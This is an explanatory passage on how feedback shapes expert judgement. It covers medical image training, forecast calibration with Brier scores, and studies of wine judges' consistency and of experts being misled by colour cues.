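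The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence. Engineers and weather forecasters, for example, often refuse to give opinions outside their own area. Kahneman and Klein suggest that such people learn the limits of their knowledge from clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. They still advise judging an intuition by the environment and by the person's history of learning in it.

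### What Kahneman and Klein still disputed

Some of Kahneman and Klein's remaining disagreement comes from judging experts by different standards. Researchers in Klein's tradition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. A fire captain counts as an expert if other firefighters say that a blaze would have spread less under his command. Researchers in Kahneman's tradition prefer to compare a professional with the best formula that uses the same information. An experienced clinician could easily do better than a novice but worse than the formula, in which case Klein's tradition would call her skilled and Kahneman's would call her judgement flawed.

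Kahneman and Klein also disagreed about checklists in a joint interview with McKinsey Quarterly. Klein accepts them for repetitive tasks in predictable conditions, such as preparing an aircraft for take-off. He thinks they are less useful in ambiguous situations, since it takes expertise to tell whether the condition for each step has been met. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in uncertain situations, because a checklist may keep them from becoming overconfident. He would also delay intuition until all the information is in. Klein worries that methods for preventing mistakes can get in the way of insight. Neither offered evidence in the interview to settle these points, and they may well be thinking of different tasks.

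### Learning to read X-rays

Medical images are useful for testing whether feedback improves judgement, because later surgery or tests can often show what was really there. Chen, HolcDorf and colleagues (2017), in *Perceptual training to improve hip fracture identification in conventional radiographs*, showed hip X-rays to about 140 people with no medical training, mostly students, and asked them whether each hip was broken. Surgeons had confirmed every fracture, so the answer key didn't depend on anyone's reading of the X-ray. The computer immediately told participants whether they were right and, after a mistake, showed the image again, with arrows pointing to the fracture if there was one.

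In *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods* (Marris, Perfors and colleagues, 2023), the students were right 55.9% of the time before training, where guessing would give 50%. The final test used new images. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of training, which ranged from 200 to 1,280 images. After two training sessions, the students averaged about 90%, compared with 94% for the experts.

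Chen and colleagues estimate that the best students could match certified radiologists after 1,121 images, or about 52 minutes of training. The estimate is for only the top five of the more than twenty students in each experiment. They chose these students using the first half of the test and scored them on the second half, which reduces the role of luck. They argue that the comparison is fair because radiologists are also a selected group. But the study compared students with only five radiologists, and the average student never caught up with them. The task was also a single yes-or-no question about one kind of injury, which is a small part of a radiologist's work.

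Chen and colleagues also found that students who trained only on the harder images did worse than those who trained on a random selection. The researchers had predicted the opposite, and they suspect that the hard images gave students a distorted idea of what hips normally look like. Beginners may first have to learn what is typical, so this result is compatible with the advice that experienced people need challenging practice. Showing 320 images twice worked as well as showing 640 different ones, which is useful for courses where good examples are scarce.

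The experiments leave some doubt about how much of the improvement came from feedback, because they had no untrained comparison group and students kept improving during the final test, when nobody told them whether they were right. *Visual perceptual learning of mammographic lesions* (Frank, 2020) varied the feedback, training 72 people of college age to find one of two signs of breast cancer with detailed feedback, partial feedback or none. People who looked for calcifications needed at least partial feedback to improve. People who looked for distortions of the breast tissue, which have a more complex appearance, improved only with detailed feedback. Neither skill lasted six months without detailed feedback. Each combination of sign and feedback had only 12 people, so the exact pattern may not hold up, but it fits the idea that a subtle feature is hard to learn from "right" and "wrong" alone.

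More detail doesn't always help. Marris and colleagues taught people to grade the amount of fat in a liver from ultrasound images, on a scale from 1 to 7. After 400 practice images with immediate feedback, 90 novices had reduced their average error by about 0.7 of a grade. They were still less accurate than radiologists, and most of their progress came in the first of four sessions. In a further experiment with 200 people, some trainees received images annotated with the three features radiologists said they used. These trainees improved no more than the others.

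Marris and colleagues offer a plausible reason. When they questioned the radiologists further, they found that the radiologists were reasoning from how ultrasound works. For example, a radiologist might notice from the blood vessels that the machine's gain was set too high, and then interpret the brightness of the liver differently. Beginners would not learn to do that by looking at marked features.

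A list of features can even make experts less accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe a study in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. First reading a list of the features in the picture, only some of which mattered, made trainee doctors more accurate but dermatologists and family doctors less accurate. The experienced doctors presumably already knew where to look, and the list drew their attention to irrelevant details.

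### Transfer and retention

*Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020) observed both memory for particular images and a more general skill in the same people. On each trial, 60 novices saw two chest X-rays, chose the one with a tumour and clicked where they thought it was. They received feedback on both answers. Before training they could not tell healthy lungs from cancerous ones at all. After four days they could do so fairly well, including with images they had never seen.

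Sha and colleagues also tested most of the novices on X-rays with the tumour cut out. The novices had become better at classifying the images they had trained on, even though the tumour was missing. They must have remembered incidental details, such as an unusually dark rib cage. They could not do this with new images.

The general skill also had limits. On new images, the novices reported a tumour in 66% of cases where it was most obvious and 41% of cases where it was faintest. They also reported tumours in 41% of healthy lungs.

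Skill with one kind of image may not help much with another. Chen and colleagues expect some transfer from hips to other bones but did not test it. In *Prostate MRI learning curves*, 14 trainees new to prostate scans each read 200 with feedback. Ten were radiology trainees with a median of 2.7 years' experience, and four were urology trainees who had never worked with medical images. By the end, the two groups agreed with the expert verdict about equally often (77.4% and 80.9%). Earlier experience made no clear difference to detecting suspicious areas, although it helped slightly with judging whether a tumour had spread beyond the prostate. Because one group had only four people, the comparison can rule out a large advantage from earlier experience but not a smaller one.

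Gains can also fade quickly. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, trained 15 novices to judge breast X-rays after seeing them for half a second. The novices were told only whether each image was normal or abnormal. Some images had no visible tumour but came from women who had cancer in the other breast or developed it later. Twelve of the 15 improved, even on these images, but a week later they had lost much of the gain. Raat and colleagues connect this loss with findings that radiologists' ability to make such rapid judgements correlates with the number of cases they read each year, not with their years of experience.

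Regular practice may be enough to keep a skill without further feedback. *The effect of testing and feedback on the forgetting curves*, a 2019 randomised trial, followed 106 medical trainees who had practised on 80 elbow X-rays. Those who then went a year without tests lost about 8% relative to the others. Trainees who read 20 test cases every two months showed no significant loss, whether or not they got the answers. Feedback seems to matter more for learning to recognise a fracture than for remembering how.

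### Matching confidence to results

A judge can also use feedback to learn how much to trust herself. The standard way to score stated confidence is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For events that either happen or don't, it is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

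Suppose an editor estimates the chance that each of ten novels will sell out its first printing. She gives five of them 90% and the other five 20%.

| Forecast | Novels | Sold out | Actual rate | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9² = 1.65 |
| 20% | 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 × 0.8² + 4 × 0.2² = 0.80 |
| **All** | **10** | **4** | **40%** | **2.45** |

Her Brier score is 2.45/10, or 0.245. In 1973 Allan Murphy, another meteorologist, showed how to split the score into three parts:

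Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between the probability she gave and how often the prediction came true. For the first group the gap is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and for the second it is zero. Since each group contains half the novels, the error is 0.5 × 0.3² = 0.045. Meteorologists often call this error "reliability", but they don't mean consistency across repeated judgements.

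Resolution measures how far the groups' success rates are from the overall rate of 40%. Both groups differ from it by 0.2, so resolution is 0.2² = 0.04. This is the part of the score closest to discrimination, because separating likely successes from unlikely ones improves her score. Uncertainty depends only on the overall rate and is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The three parts give 0.045 − 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.245, as before.

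The editor can tell better prospects from worse ones, but she is so overconfident that her score is slightly worse than the 0.24 she would have got by saying 40% for every book. If she learned to say 60% where she now says 90%, her score would improve to 0.20, even if she knew no more about novels. Training in calibration can therefore make forecasts more accurate without improving discrimination.

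Ten forecasts are far too few for her to learn this. Even if her 90% forecasts were well calibrated, three or fewer out of five would come true about 8% of the time by chance. She would need dozens of forecasts at each level to learn much about her confidence, and a publisher may take years to produce that many results.

Murphy and Robert Winkler, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), found that American weather forecasters' stated chances of rain closely matched how often it rained. Forecasters make such predictions daily, learn the result almost at once and can't influence it. These conditions are much better than most people's, which may explain why the forecasters avoided the usual overconfidence.

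Feedback can quickly teach some people how sure to be of their answers. In *Training for Calibration* (1980), Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer sets of 200 general knowledge questions and state how sure they were of each answer. After each set, participants received a detailed summary of how their confidence compared with their results. Those who began badly calibrated improved, and nearly all of the improvement came after the first summary, though many more sessions followed. This suggests that they were correcting a general tendency to be too sure, which takes much less time than learning new cues.

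The largest test of forecasting training comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that Tetlock helped to lead. The team recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast political and economic events in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, and randomly assigned some of them to a training module that took less than an hour. The module taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened in the past and to revise their forecasts as news came in. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) reports that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than the control group's in each of four years.

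That gain is modest, but large for an hour's work. A forecaster with a score of 0.20 would improve to about 0.18 to 0.19. The result is consistent with Tetlock's earlier finding about long-term forecasts, because most of the tournament questions concerned events within the following year or so. It is better evidence about teaching than about feedback, because the control group forecast the same events and could learn from the same outcomes, so the difference between the groups came from the module.

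It is less clear whether calibration carries over to other subjects. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found modest transfer to some related tasks and none to others. The Good Judgment Project's module worked on a wide range of political and economic questions, but that doesn't show it would help people judge novels.

The benefits of feedback probably transfer only partly to other kinds of judgement. A general habit, such as checking how often similar predictions have come true, could be useful anywhere, but a specific correction might do harm elsewhere. The editor who learns to say 60% when she feels 90% sure about novels may be right 90% of the time when she feels equally sure about cookbooks, so the same correction would make her underconfident about them. Since expertise tends to be fractionated, she would need separate feedback on each kind of book.

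### When the feedback is someone else's opinion

Most of the feedback people receive on their judgements of wine, art or writing is other people's opinions. A teacher corrects a score, a jury awards the prize to a different book, or a critic praises a painting that the student had dismissed. Such feedback can be quick and clear. If the teacher has steady preferences, it is also highly regular, so predicting what the teacher will say meets both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. A diligent student should become good at predicting this, even if the teacher, like the trainer who overrated oak, is wrong about wine.

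Some of the medical studies have the same weakness. They show that training brought people closer to the experts, but not that the experts were right. Marris and colleagues had no objective measure of the fat in each liver, so they used the average grade from five experts as the answer key. They also left out images on which the experts had clearly disagreed. The trainees on prostate scans were also learning to match an expert verdict, and by the end they agreed with it about as closely as experts agree with each other.

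Suppose a student calls a wine too sour and her teacher replies that it is well balanced. She may have missed the sweetness that offsets the acid, the teacher may be wrong, or they may have different tastes. She can't tell which from the correction alone. But if a student misses a fracture on an X-ray and learns that a surgeon has seen it directly, she knows she made a mistake.

The teacher's opinion can still help if it directs the student's attention to something she can check for herself. He might tell her to hold the wine in her mouth and wait for a taste of ripe fruit, much as the arrows pointed out a fracture. Kahneman and Klein mention that weaker chess grandmasters could see why a star player's move was good once someone led them through it, though they couldn't have found it alone. Critics and teachers often work this way. But a student who expects ripe fruit may report it whether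 or not it is there. Her teacher could test for this by serving the wine again, unlabelled, among others that lack the flavour.

Opinions are also more informative when people form them separately. In his McKinsey Quarterly interview, Kahneman describes an experiment in which people estimate the number of coins in a jar. If they hear each other's guesses, the first ones influence the rest, and averaging no longer cancels out their errors. He recommends that members of a group write down their conclusions before any discussion. The same advice would suit a tasting class, because a student learns much more from ten people disagreeing with her if they scored the wine alone than if nine of them had just heard the first one speak.

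Commercial success can be wicked feedback in Hogarth's sense, even though it looks more objective than other kinds. A publisher who believes in a novel will probably print more copies and spend more on advertising. If the book sells well, he takes the sales as proof of his judgement, although the advertising may have produced them. He also seldom learns how the manuscripts he turned down would have sold. After thirty years he could have many successes and great confidence in his taste, but have had little chance to discover his mistakes.

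## Do expert wine judges agree with themselves and with each other?

Wine judges get most of their feedback from other judges, but serving them the same wine twice without telling them tests their consistency in a way that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the wine. A judge who gives it a gold medal the first time and no medal the second has contradicted herself.

### The California State Fair study

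Hodgson ran his test at the California State Fair's wine competition from 2005 to 2008, with 65 to 70 judges each year. The judges worked in panels of four, and the three hidden repeats were in a set of about 30 glasses.

About 10% of the judges always kept their three scores for a wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from Bronze to Gold or further. Hodgson also found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked.

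He then analysed the panels with analysis of variance, a method that divides the variation in scores among its possible sources. The awards depended on the wine alone in only about half of the panels. In the others, another factor, such as which judge was scoring, also had a detectable effect.

If consistency is a lasting skill, judges who are consistent one year should tend to be consistent in another. Hodgson could check this for 26 judges, and the correlation between their consistency in different years was −0.01. This is only weak evidence against a lasting skill, because with so few judges the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.40 to 0.38. Each judge's result for a year also came from only a few repeated wines, so luck had a large effect on it. That would pull the correlation towards zero even if some judges were more consistent than others.

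Bodington (2017), in *The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates*, examined four blind tastings in which judges unknowingly rated the same wine more than once. The judges were far from perfect at repeating their ratings, but they did better than chance. About a third of them came within one rank of an exact repeat, and two thirds came within two ranks.

### Repeating a score and telling wines apart

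Hidden repeats also make it possible to calculate the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency that Weiss and Shanteau proposed in *Empirical assessment of expertise*. Its full name is the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, and for numerical scores it is

CWS = variance between wines / variance within repeats

In the made-up example below, two judges each taste three wines three times without knowing it.

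| | Wine 1 | Wine 2 | Wine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge X** | 90, 94, 92 | 88, 84, 86 | 80, 82, 78 |
| **Judge Y** | 80, 94, 87 | 95, 81, 88 | 86, 79, 93 |

Judge X's average scores for the three wines are 92, 86 and 80, which have a variance of 36. Multiplying this by three, because each average comes from three scores, gives 108. Her scores for any one wine have a variance of only 4, so her ratio is 108/4, or 27. With the multiplication by three, a judge who can't tell the wines apart will typically have a ratio of around 1.

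Judge Y's averages are 87, 88 and 86. Their variance is 1, which becomes 3 after the same adjustment. Her repeat scores for each wine have a variance of 49, so her ratio is 3/49, or about 0.06. Her scores vary widely, but they hardly depend on which wine she is tasting.

Real judges can differ this much. On one of Hodgson's panels, the ratio was about 30 for Judge 4 and about 0.07 for Judge 2, although both tasted the same wines.

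Luck can produce high ratios when there are so few repeats. A judge who scored these nine glasses at random would get a ratio above 5 about one time in twenty, so about three out of 65 such judges would. A ratio of 27 would occur only about one time in a thousand. Anyone who picks out the best judges from a single tasting will therefore probably include some who were just lucky, and they will look ordinary the following year.

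Studies outside wine give mixed evidence on whether the ratio rises with training and experience. In 2005 Shanteau and colleagues found that it kept rising as people practised simulated air traffic control, even after the number of accidents had stopped falling. But Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, found no relationship between pilots' flight experience and their ratios when rating the risk in weather scenarios. The ratios of qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students did not differ significantly. A geography student can get a high ratio by applying a simple rule every time, even if an experienced pilot would consider the rule dangerous.

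### Is a competition a fair test?

Judges at the State Fair might taste up to 150 wines in a day, which would tire the palate. The order of the wines may also affect their ratings. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, mentions judges who say they are tempted to overrate a dry, acidic wine after several sweeter ones because it is refreshing. He adds that glasses of the same wine may differ in temperature or exposure to air. Some apparent inconsistency may therefore reflect real differences in what the judge tasted.

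Tiredness probably doesn't fully explain Hodgson's results. He hid the three glasses in the same flight, so a judge tasted fewer than 30 others between the first and the last. Fatigue that built up over the day would have shifted all three scores by a similar amount, although it might also have made her scoring more erratic. Competitions also award their medals under the conditions Hodgson studied, even if judges would do much better with ten wines and a rested palate.

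Another possible defence is that the wines were too similar. Producers have little reason to pay to enter their worst wines, and a narrower range of quality lowers correlations even if the judges are equally careful. Suppose a judge's errors have a variance of 4. If the differences she perceives between the wines also have a variance of 4, her repeat scores will correlate at 4/8, or 0.50. If she tasted a more varied selection, with a variance of 16, the correlation would be 16/20, or 0.80, without any improvement in her judgement.

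This is a good reason to be careful when comparing correlations from different tastings. It explains less convincingly why a judge would give the same wine Bronze and then Gold, because the gap between two scores for one wine doesn't directly depend on the other wines. The other wines may have an indirect effect, though, because judges who expect to award every kind of medal may spread similar wines across the whole scale, which would magnify their errors.

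Medal bands can also make judges look more or less consistent than they are. Under the rules of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV), as Bodington describes them, Bronze starts at 80 points, Silver at 85 and Gold at 90. A judge who scores a wine 84 and then 85 moves it from Bronze to Silver, while a judge who scores it 85 and then 89 gives it Silver both times. Moving from Bronze to Gold takes at least six points, so the boundaries alone can't explain the largest changes in medal.

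Judges seem to have the medal thresholds in mind when they score. Bodington reports that 8,400 ratings under the OIV rules bunched just below those thresholds. Scores at another competition bunched at nearly every multiple of five. Judges using a 100-point scale may therefore make far fewer distinctions than the scale allows.

The scale might explain why these judges were more consistent about wines they disliked, and more likely to repeat a rejection than a gold medal. A judge could think a poor wine deserves 70 points the first time and 78 the next. If everything below 80 gets no award, her verdict will be the same both times, whereas a wine she likes can move between several medals. But the greater consistency may also be real, since an obvious fault is probably easier to recognise again than excellence.

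### Evidence from a course for judges

The largest study of self-consistency, *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008), used scores collected over 15 years from 571 tasters in an Australian course rather than a competition. Three quarters were winemakers, and most of the others were wine traders or researchers. They knew the course would measure their performance, but not which wines in the large flights were duplicates. They scored overall quality on a 20-point scale and could weigh the aspects of a wine however they liked.

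About two thirds of the tasters were significantly reliable with red wines, but only half were with whites. In this study, "reliable" meant that a taster's two sets of scores rose and fell together, even if one set was two points higher throughout. Gawel and Godden tested separately whether the scores were close and whether they fell into the same quality category, and most tasters did fairly well on these tests too. Most also separated the wines well, so they had not done so by giving every wine a similar score.

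These results are more encouraging than Hodgson's, but the standard was lower, because tasters only had to do better than chance to count as significantly reliable. Half of the tasters did not meet this standard with white wines, although some might have with more duplicates. Gawel and Godden suggest that tasters did better with reds because they used the depth of colour as a clue to quality.

The course trains people who may become judges at Australian wine shows. Its aims include teaching show-judging techniques and challenging the criteria tasters use to make decisions, according to the Australian Wine Research Institute's student notes, *The Advanced Wine Assessment Course* (2022). Gawel and Godden found no systematic change in performance over the 15 years, but they compared successive groups of students, so their result can't show whether the course improved anyone.

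How many judges count as experts depends on the threshold. *How Expert are "Expert" Wine Judges?* (Hodgson, 2009) proposed a weighted kappa of 0.7. Unlike ordinary kappa, weighted kappa penalises small disagreements, such as Silver followed by Gold, less than large ones. Fewer than 30% of the judges reached 0.7 in both groups, those at the State Fair and those on the Australian course. The threshold is partly conventional, and more judges would probably have reached it with a more varied set of wines.

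Hodgson and Cao (2013), in *Criteria for Accrediting Expert Wine Judges*, designed a test of consistency that accounts for luck. They calculated how likely a judge was to give an identical wine similar awards by chance, using stricter and looser definitions of "similar". When they applied the test to results from a major competition, few judges passed, and many of those who failed had vast experience in the wine industry. Long experience therefore doesn't guarantee consistency, though it might still help.

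A judge may also be consistent with one kind of wine and not with another. In *Evaluating the value of replicate tastings of a given wine*, members of the American Association of Wine Economists blindly tasted three glasses of one Sauvignon Blanc and three of one Pinotage, a South African red, along with five other wines of each type. The researchers expected tasters who scored the repeated wine reliably to score the others reliably too. This was largely true for Sauvignon Blanc but barely true for Pinotage. The result fits the idea that expertise is fractionated, and it suggests that a competition shouldn't accredit a judge for every category based on one repeated wine.

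### How much of the disagreement is noise?

*Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) brought together earlier results on how well wine judges agree with themselves and with each other. On average, a judge's repeat scores correlated at 0.50, while the scores of two different judges correlated at 0.34. Meteorologists did much better, with averages of 0.91 and 0.75.

It would be natural to conclude from the 0.34 that wine judges have very different tastes. But judges who can't repeat their own scores can't match each other's closely either, even if they have the same taste. Spearman's formula for noisy measures can be turned round to estimate how well two judges would agree if each of them could be averaged over a great many tastings:

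agreement without noise = observed agreement / √(self-consistency of judge A × self-consistency of judge B)

With Ashton's averages, this is 0.34 / √(0.50 × 0.50), or 0.68. The same calculation for meteorologists gives 0.75/0.91, or about 0.82. Removing the noise therefore reduces the gap in agreement between the two professions from 0.41 to 0.14.

We can also use the averages to split the variance in a typical judge's scores into three parts. The correlation between two judges gives the share that comes from opinions they have in common. Subtracting that correlation from a judge's self-consistency gives the share that comes from the judge's own settled opinions, and the rest is noise.

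| | Shared with other judges | Judge's own settled opinions | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wine** | 34% | 16% | 50% |
| **Meteorology** | 75% | 16% | 9% |

On this estimate, lasting differences of opinion account for the same share of the variance in wine judges' scores as in meteorologists'. Wine judges agree less mainly because their scores are much noisier. About three quarters of the variance they don't share is noise, and a quarter comes from lasting differences in taste. Teaching every judge the same standard could remove those differences, but it would have little effect on agreement unless it also made the judges more consistent with themselves.

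These figures assume that all judges are equally self-consistent, that the two averages describe the same people tasting the same wines, and that different judges' errors are unrelated. If a whole panel overrates a wine because it was served after several sweet ones, the shared mistake will count as agreement and 0.68 will be too high. A judge who recognises a repeated wine will look more self-consistent than she is, which makes 0.68 too low. If she tastes the wine again a year later, a real change of opinion will count as noise. Judges can also share prejudices, so the shared part of their scores does not necessarily measure quality.

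A panel's average scores are much more repeatable than an individual judge's scores. In *Evaluation of Wine Quality Using a Small-Panel Hedonic Scaling Method*, Lawless and colleagues (1997) had four panels rate how much they liked 14 American Sauvignon Blancs. Three panels were very experienced at judging wine, and the fourth consisted of consumers. The average scores of a six-person panel correlated at 0.90 when the panel repeated the tasting. Most of the difference between this figure and Ashton's 0.50 comes from averaging. For six judges with the shares in the table, average scores would correlate at about 0.81 between tastings.

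The experienced panels in this study did better than the consumers. This is evidence that wine judges have some skill that ordinary drinkers lack, although people with steadier palates may also be more likely to take up judging. It also shows that judges with only modest self-consistency can still be useful, though a judge who is better than a typical consumer may be too erratic for a producer to rely on her verdict alone.

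### Judges who disagree with the panel

More recent data from the California State Fair show somewhat better agreement than Ashton's average. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) analysed the scores of 54 judges who between them rated 2,811 wines in a commercial competition. Most judges' ratings correlated strongly and positively with those of other judges, but about 10% of the judges gave ratings that looked no different from random ones. In his 2023 review, Bodington reports that correlations between pairs of judges at the 2019 State Fair were mostly between 0.3 and 0.7.

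Some of this agreement may come from what the judges read about the wines. The State Fair's scoring forms list each wine's grape variety, vintage, alcohol and residual sugar, and shared expectations about a grape or a vintage could lead judges to give similar scores.

A low correlation with other judges doesn't prove that a judge is guessing, either. She might have an unusual taste that she applies consistently. Comparing her scores with the rest of the panel's can't distinguish this from random scoring, but serving her the same wine more than once without telling her can.

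The same problem arises wherever organisers use agreement to check their tasters. The body that certifies Vinho Verde, a Portuguese wine, asked mathematicians to help improve its tasting methods. *Enhancing Wine Sensory Evaluation* (2026) describes a program they developed that measures, among other things, how far each taster departs from the panel's median score. This can reveal a taster who is unusually harsh or careless. But dismissing everyone who often departed from the median would raise agreement even if some of them had been noticing faults that the others missed.

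Competition rules can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The OIV's rules exclude from a wine's final score any judge's mark that is more than seven points from the average. This protects a wine from one judge's mistake, but it also discards a justified low mark from the only judge who noticed a fault.

### What happens to the medals

Paroissien and Visser (2020) found that wines that won medals in French competitions sold for about 13% more. Yet the differences between winning and losing wines are often too small for judges to detect reliably.

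De Nicolò and Dubois (2025), in *Quality Certification under Uncertainty*, analysed the scores of 464 wines from the 2022 Citadelles du Vin competition in France, where five judges scored each wine. On average, two wines' scores had to differ by about two points before the gap was statistically significant. A wine with 91 points was therefore not demonstrably better than one with 89.5, even though a threshold of 90 would give a gold medal only to the first. Five scores per wine were too few to show whether the two differed in quality.

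A wine's score can also depend on which jury tastes it. Average scores for red wines ranged from 81.4 in one jury to 91.0 in another. De Nicolò and Dubois rescaled the scores so that every judge had the same average and spread. Under a rule giving medals to the top quarter of white wines, this replaced 8 of the 31 winners. Rescaling removes differences in severity, but it would unfairly lower a jury's scores if its wines were better on average.

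Competitions also set different score thresholds for medals, so a wine can get different medals from juries that give it the same score. In the rules that De Nicolò and Dubois compare, 88 points earns Gold at the Concours Mondial de Bruxelles, Silver at Mundus Vini and Bronze at the Decanter World Wine Awards. About 30% of entries receive medals at the first two competitions, compared with 82% at Decanter.

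But different pass marks can't explain all the disagreement between competitions. *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (Hodgson, 2009) compared the results of more than 4,000 wines. Of the 2,440 entered in more than three competitions, 47% won gold medals, but 84% of those winners received no award in another competition. The number of golds each wine won suggested that wines with one gold were no more likely than others to win another.

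Hodgson's finding suggests that the competitions ranked the wines in different orders. If they had differed only in strictness, any wine that won Gold at a strict competition would also have won Gold at the more lenient ones. The disagreement may be partly because producers enter a wine in several competitions only when they think it has a good chance, which would leave a fairly narrow range of quality to rank. Bottles of the same wine may also have varied.

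If the results are independent, entering more competitions raises a wine's chance of winning a Gold. A wine with a 15% chance of Gold at each competition has a 48% chance of winning at least one in four attempts, which is close to the proportion Hodgson found. After ten attempts, its chance is 80%.

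## Do experts respond to the work or to its colour, price and name?

A judge who gives a wine the same score twice may still be responding to something other than its smell or taste, such as its colour. Researchers can test for this by changing or hiding one feature and keeping the rest the same. The best-known experiment of this kind used white wine dyed red, and popular accounts often misreport it.

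### The white wine dyed red

In *The Color of Odors*, Morrot, Brochet and Dubourdieu (2001) gave 54 people a white and a red Bordeaux and asked them to list words for the smells, then say which wine had more of each smell. A week later, the tasters got their lists back with two glasses of the white wine, one of them coloured red with a grape pigment. They generally described the red-coloured wine with the words they had used for the real red, and dropped the ones they had used for the white.

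The 54 tasters in Morrot and colleagues' experiment were undergraduates studying winemaking at the University of Bordeaux. Gambero Rosso's *Visual cues can be deceptive*, a typical retelling in the wine press, calls them experts and says that colour misled even the most refined of them. The researchers had no group of novices and did not measure anyone's expertise, so their experiment can't show that experts are easier to fool than other people. Four wine professionals appear in the paper, but only because the researchers analysed the vocabulary of their tasting notes.

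Bortolotti, Palumbo and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving the apparent paradox of multisensory expertise*, make these corrections and add that the second task had no right answer, because the students had to choose which of two glasses of the same wine smelled more strongly of, for example, raspberry. Smell gave them no basis for choosing, so they may have gone by colour without smelling any raspberry.

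The dye may also have had a faint smell, although Morrot and colleagues concluded from a separate test that it had none. They asked 50 other people to pick the odd glass out of three without seeing the colour, and these people were right in 120 of 300 trials. Guessing would give about 100 correct answers on average, and 120 or more only about one time in a hundred, so some people may have noticed a difference. Even so, a faint smell would hardly explain why the students chose red-wine words.

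### Are experts easier to fool?

Parr, White and Heatherbell (2003), in *The Nose Knows*, ran a similar test on 29 New Zealand wine experts and 23 social drinkers. Each person chose two words for the smell of a Chardonnay and two for the smell of a Pinot Noir. They then rated how strong those four smells were in a series of wines, including Chardonnay dyed red. Everyone smelled the wines in both clear and black glasses, so the researchers could measure how seeing the colour affected each person's ratings.

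Experts gave the dyed Chardonnay lower ratings for white-wine smells when they could see its red colour through a clear glass than when a black glass hid it, but they still rated the white-wine smells above the red-wine ones. The social drinkers' ratings did not differ measurably between the two glasses. Parr and colleagues had predicted this because people who know little about wine would have fewer expectations to mislead them. However, the social drinkers gave the dyed Chardonnay nearly the same ratings for both kinds of smell, and Parr and colleagues concluded that they had been guided less by the wine than the experts had.

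In 2019 Qian Wang and Charles Spence published a larger experiment, with 168 people. *Wine psychology* (Spence, 2020) reports that 22 described themselves as beginners, 62 as intermediates and 79 as experts. The participants tasted a white wine, a rosé and the same white wine dyed to match the rosé, and picked three words for the aroma of each wine and three for its flavour.

Bortolotti and colleagues report how similar each group's descriptions of the wines were, on a scale where 1 means identical. Descriptions of how the rosé and the dyed white smelled scored 0.89 among both intermediates and experts, but only 0.59 among beginners, so the colour influenced the experienced tasters more. They also distinguished the real rosé from the undyed white better, with similarities of 0.43 and 0.48, compared with 0.64 for beginners. The NZ Herald reported the experiment as a sign that many connoisseurs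 can't tell one bottle from another, but left out this second result.

### When colour is good evidence

Bortolotti and colleagues explain why the same people can be both better at telling wines apart and more easily misled. In real wines, colour predicts smell because the grape variety, the winemaking and the wine's age affect both. A taster who has learned these connections has good reason to expect red fruit when she sees a certain shade of pink. She goes wrong only when an experimenter changes the colour with dye.

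Their model treats the taster's impression of a smell as a compromise between what her nose tells her and what the colour leads her to expect. If the small error in seeing the colour is left out, the model gives

shift = ρn / (ρn + 1 − ρ²)

The shift is how far her impression of the dyed white moves towards the rosé, from 0 (she smells a white wine) to 1 (she smells a rosé). The correlation she has learned to expect between colour and smell is ρ, and n is the error variance of her nose relative to the variation in smell among wines. The dye has no effect if she expects no correlation (ρ = 0) or her nose makes no errors (n = 0). If she expects colour to predict smell perfectly (ρ = 1), she relies on colour completely.

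Bortolotti and colleagues compare three imaginary tasters. The table's last column shows how easily each taster can tell a real rosé from a white when she sees both. It gives the gap between her average impressions of the two wines, divided by the spread of her impressions.

| Taster | ρ | n | Shift from the dye | Separation of real wines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.3 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.2 |
| Same nose, stronger learned connection | 0.8 | 1 | 0.69 | 4.2 |
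| Better nose, same learned connection | 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.11 | 3.1 |

A better nose and a stronger learned connection both help the taster tell real wines apart. The better nose makes the dye less effective, while the stronger connection makes it more effective, as Wang and Spence found among experienced tasters. The table's values are only illustrative, so they show that this explanation is possible, not that it is true. If it is true, training can make a taster more accurate about ordinary wine without improving her sense of smell.

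Bortolotti and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weak. Their case rests largely on Wang and Spence's experiment, in which people rated their own expertise. Beginners described all the wines fairly similarly, so their descriptions had less room to shift with colour. In Bortolotti and colleagues' reanalysis, the experts' descriptions moved towards the rosé by 0.32 more than the beginners' did, but the 95% interval ran from −0.04 to 0.64. Grouping the words into Wang and Spence's seven published categories gave a clearer difference of 0.40, with an interval from 0.10 to 0.72.

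The argument is also partly circular, because the only evidence that experts have learned a stronger connection is the effect that the connection is meant to explain. Measuring the connection separately would make the argument more convincing. The effect might also come from the tasters' choice of words. An expert who sees pink may say "strawberry" out of habit, even if the wine smells the same to her as it would in a black glass. Bortolotti and colleagues suggest testing this by having people rate smells without using words.

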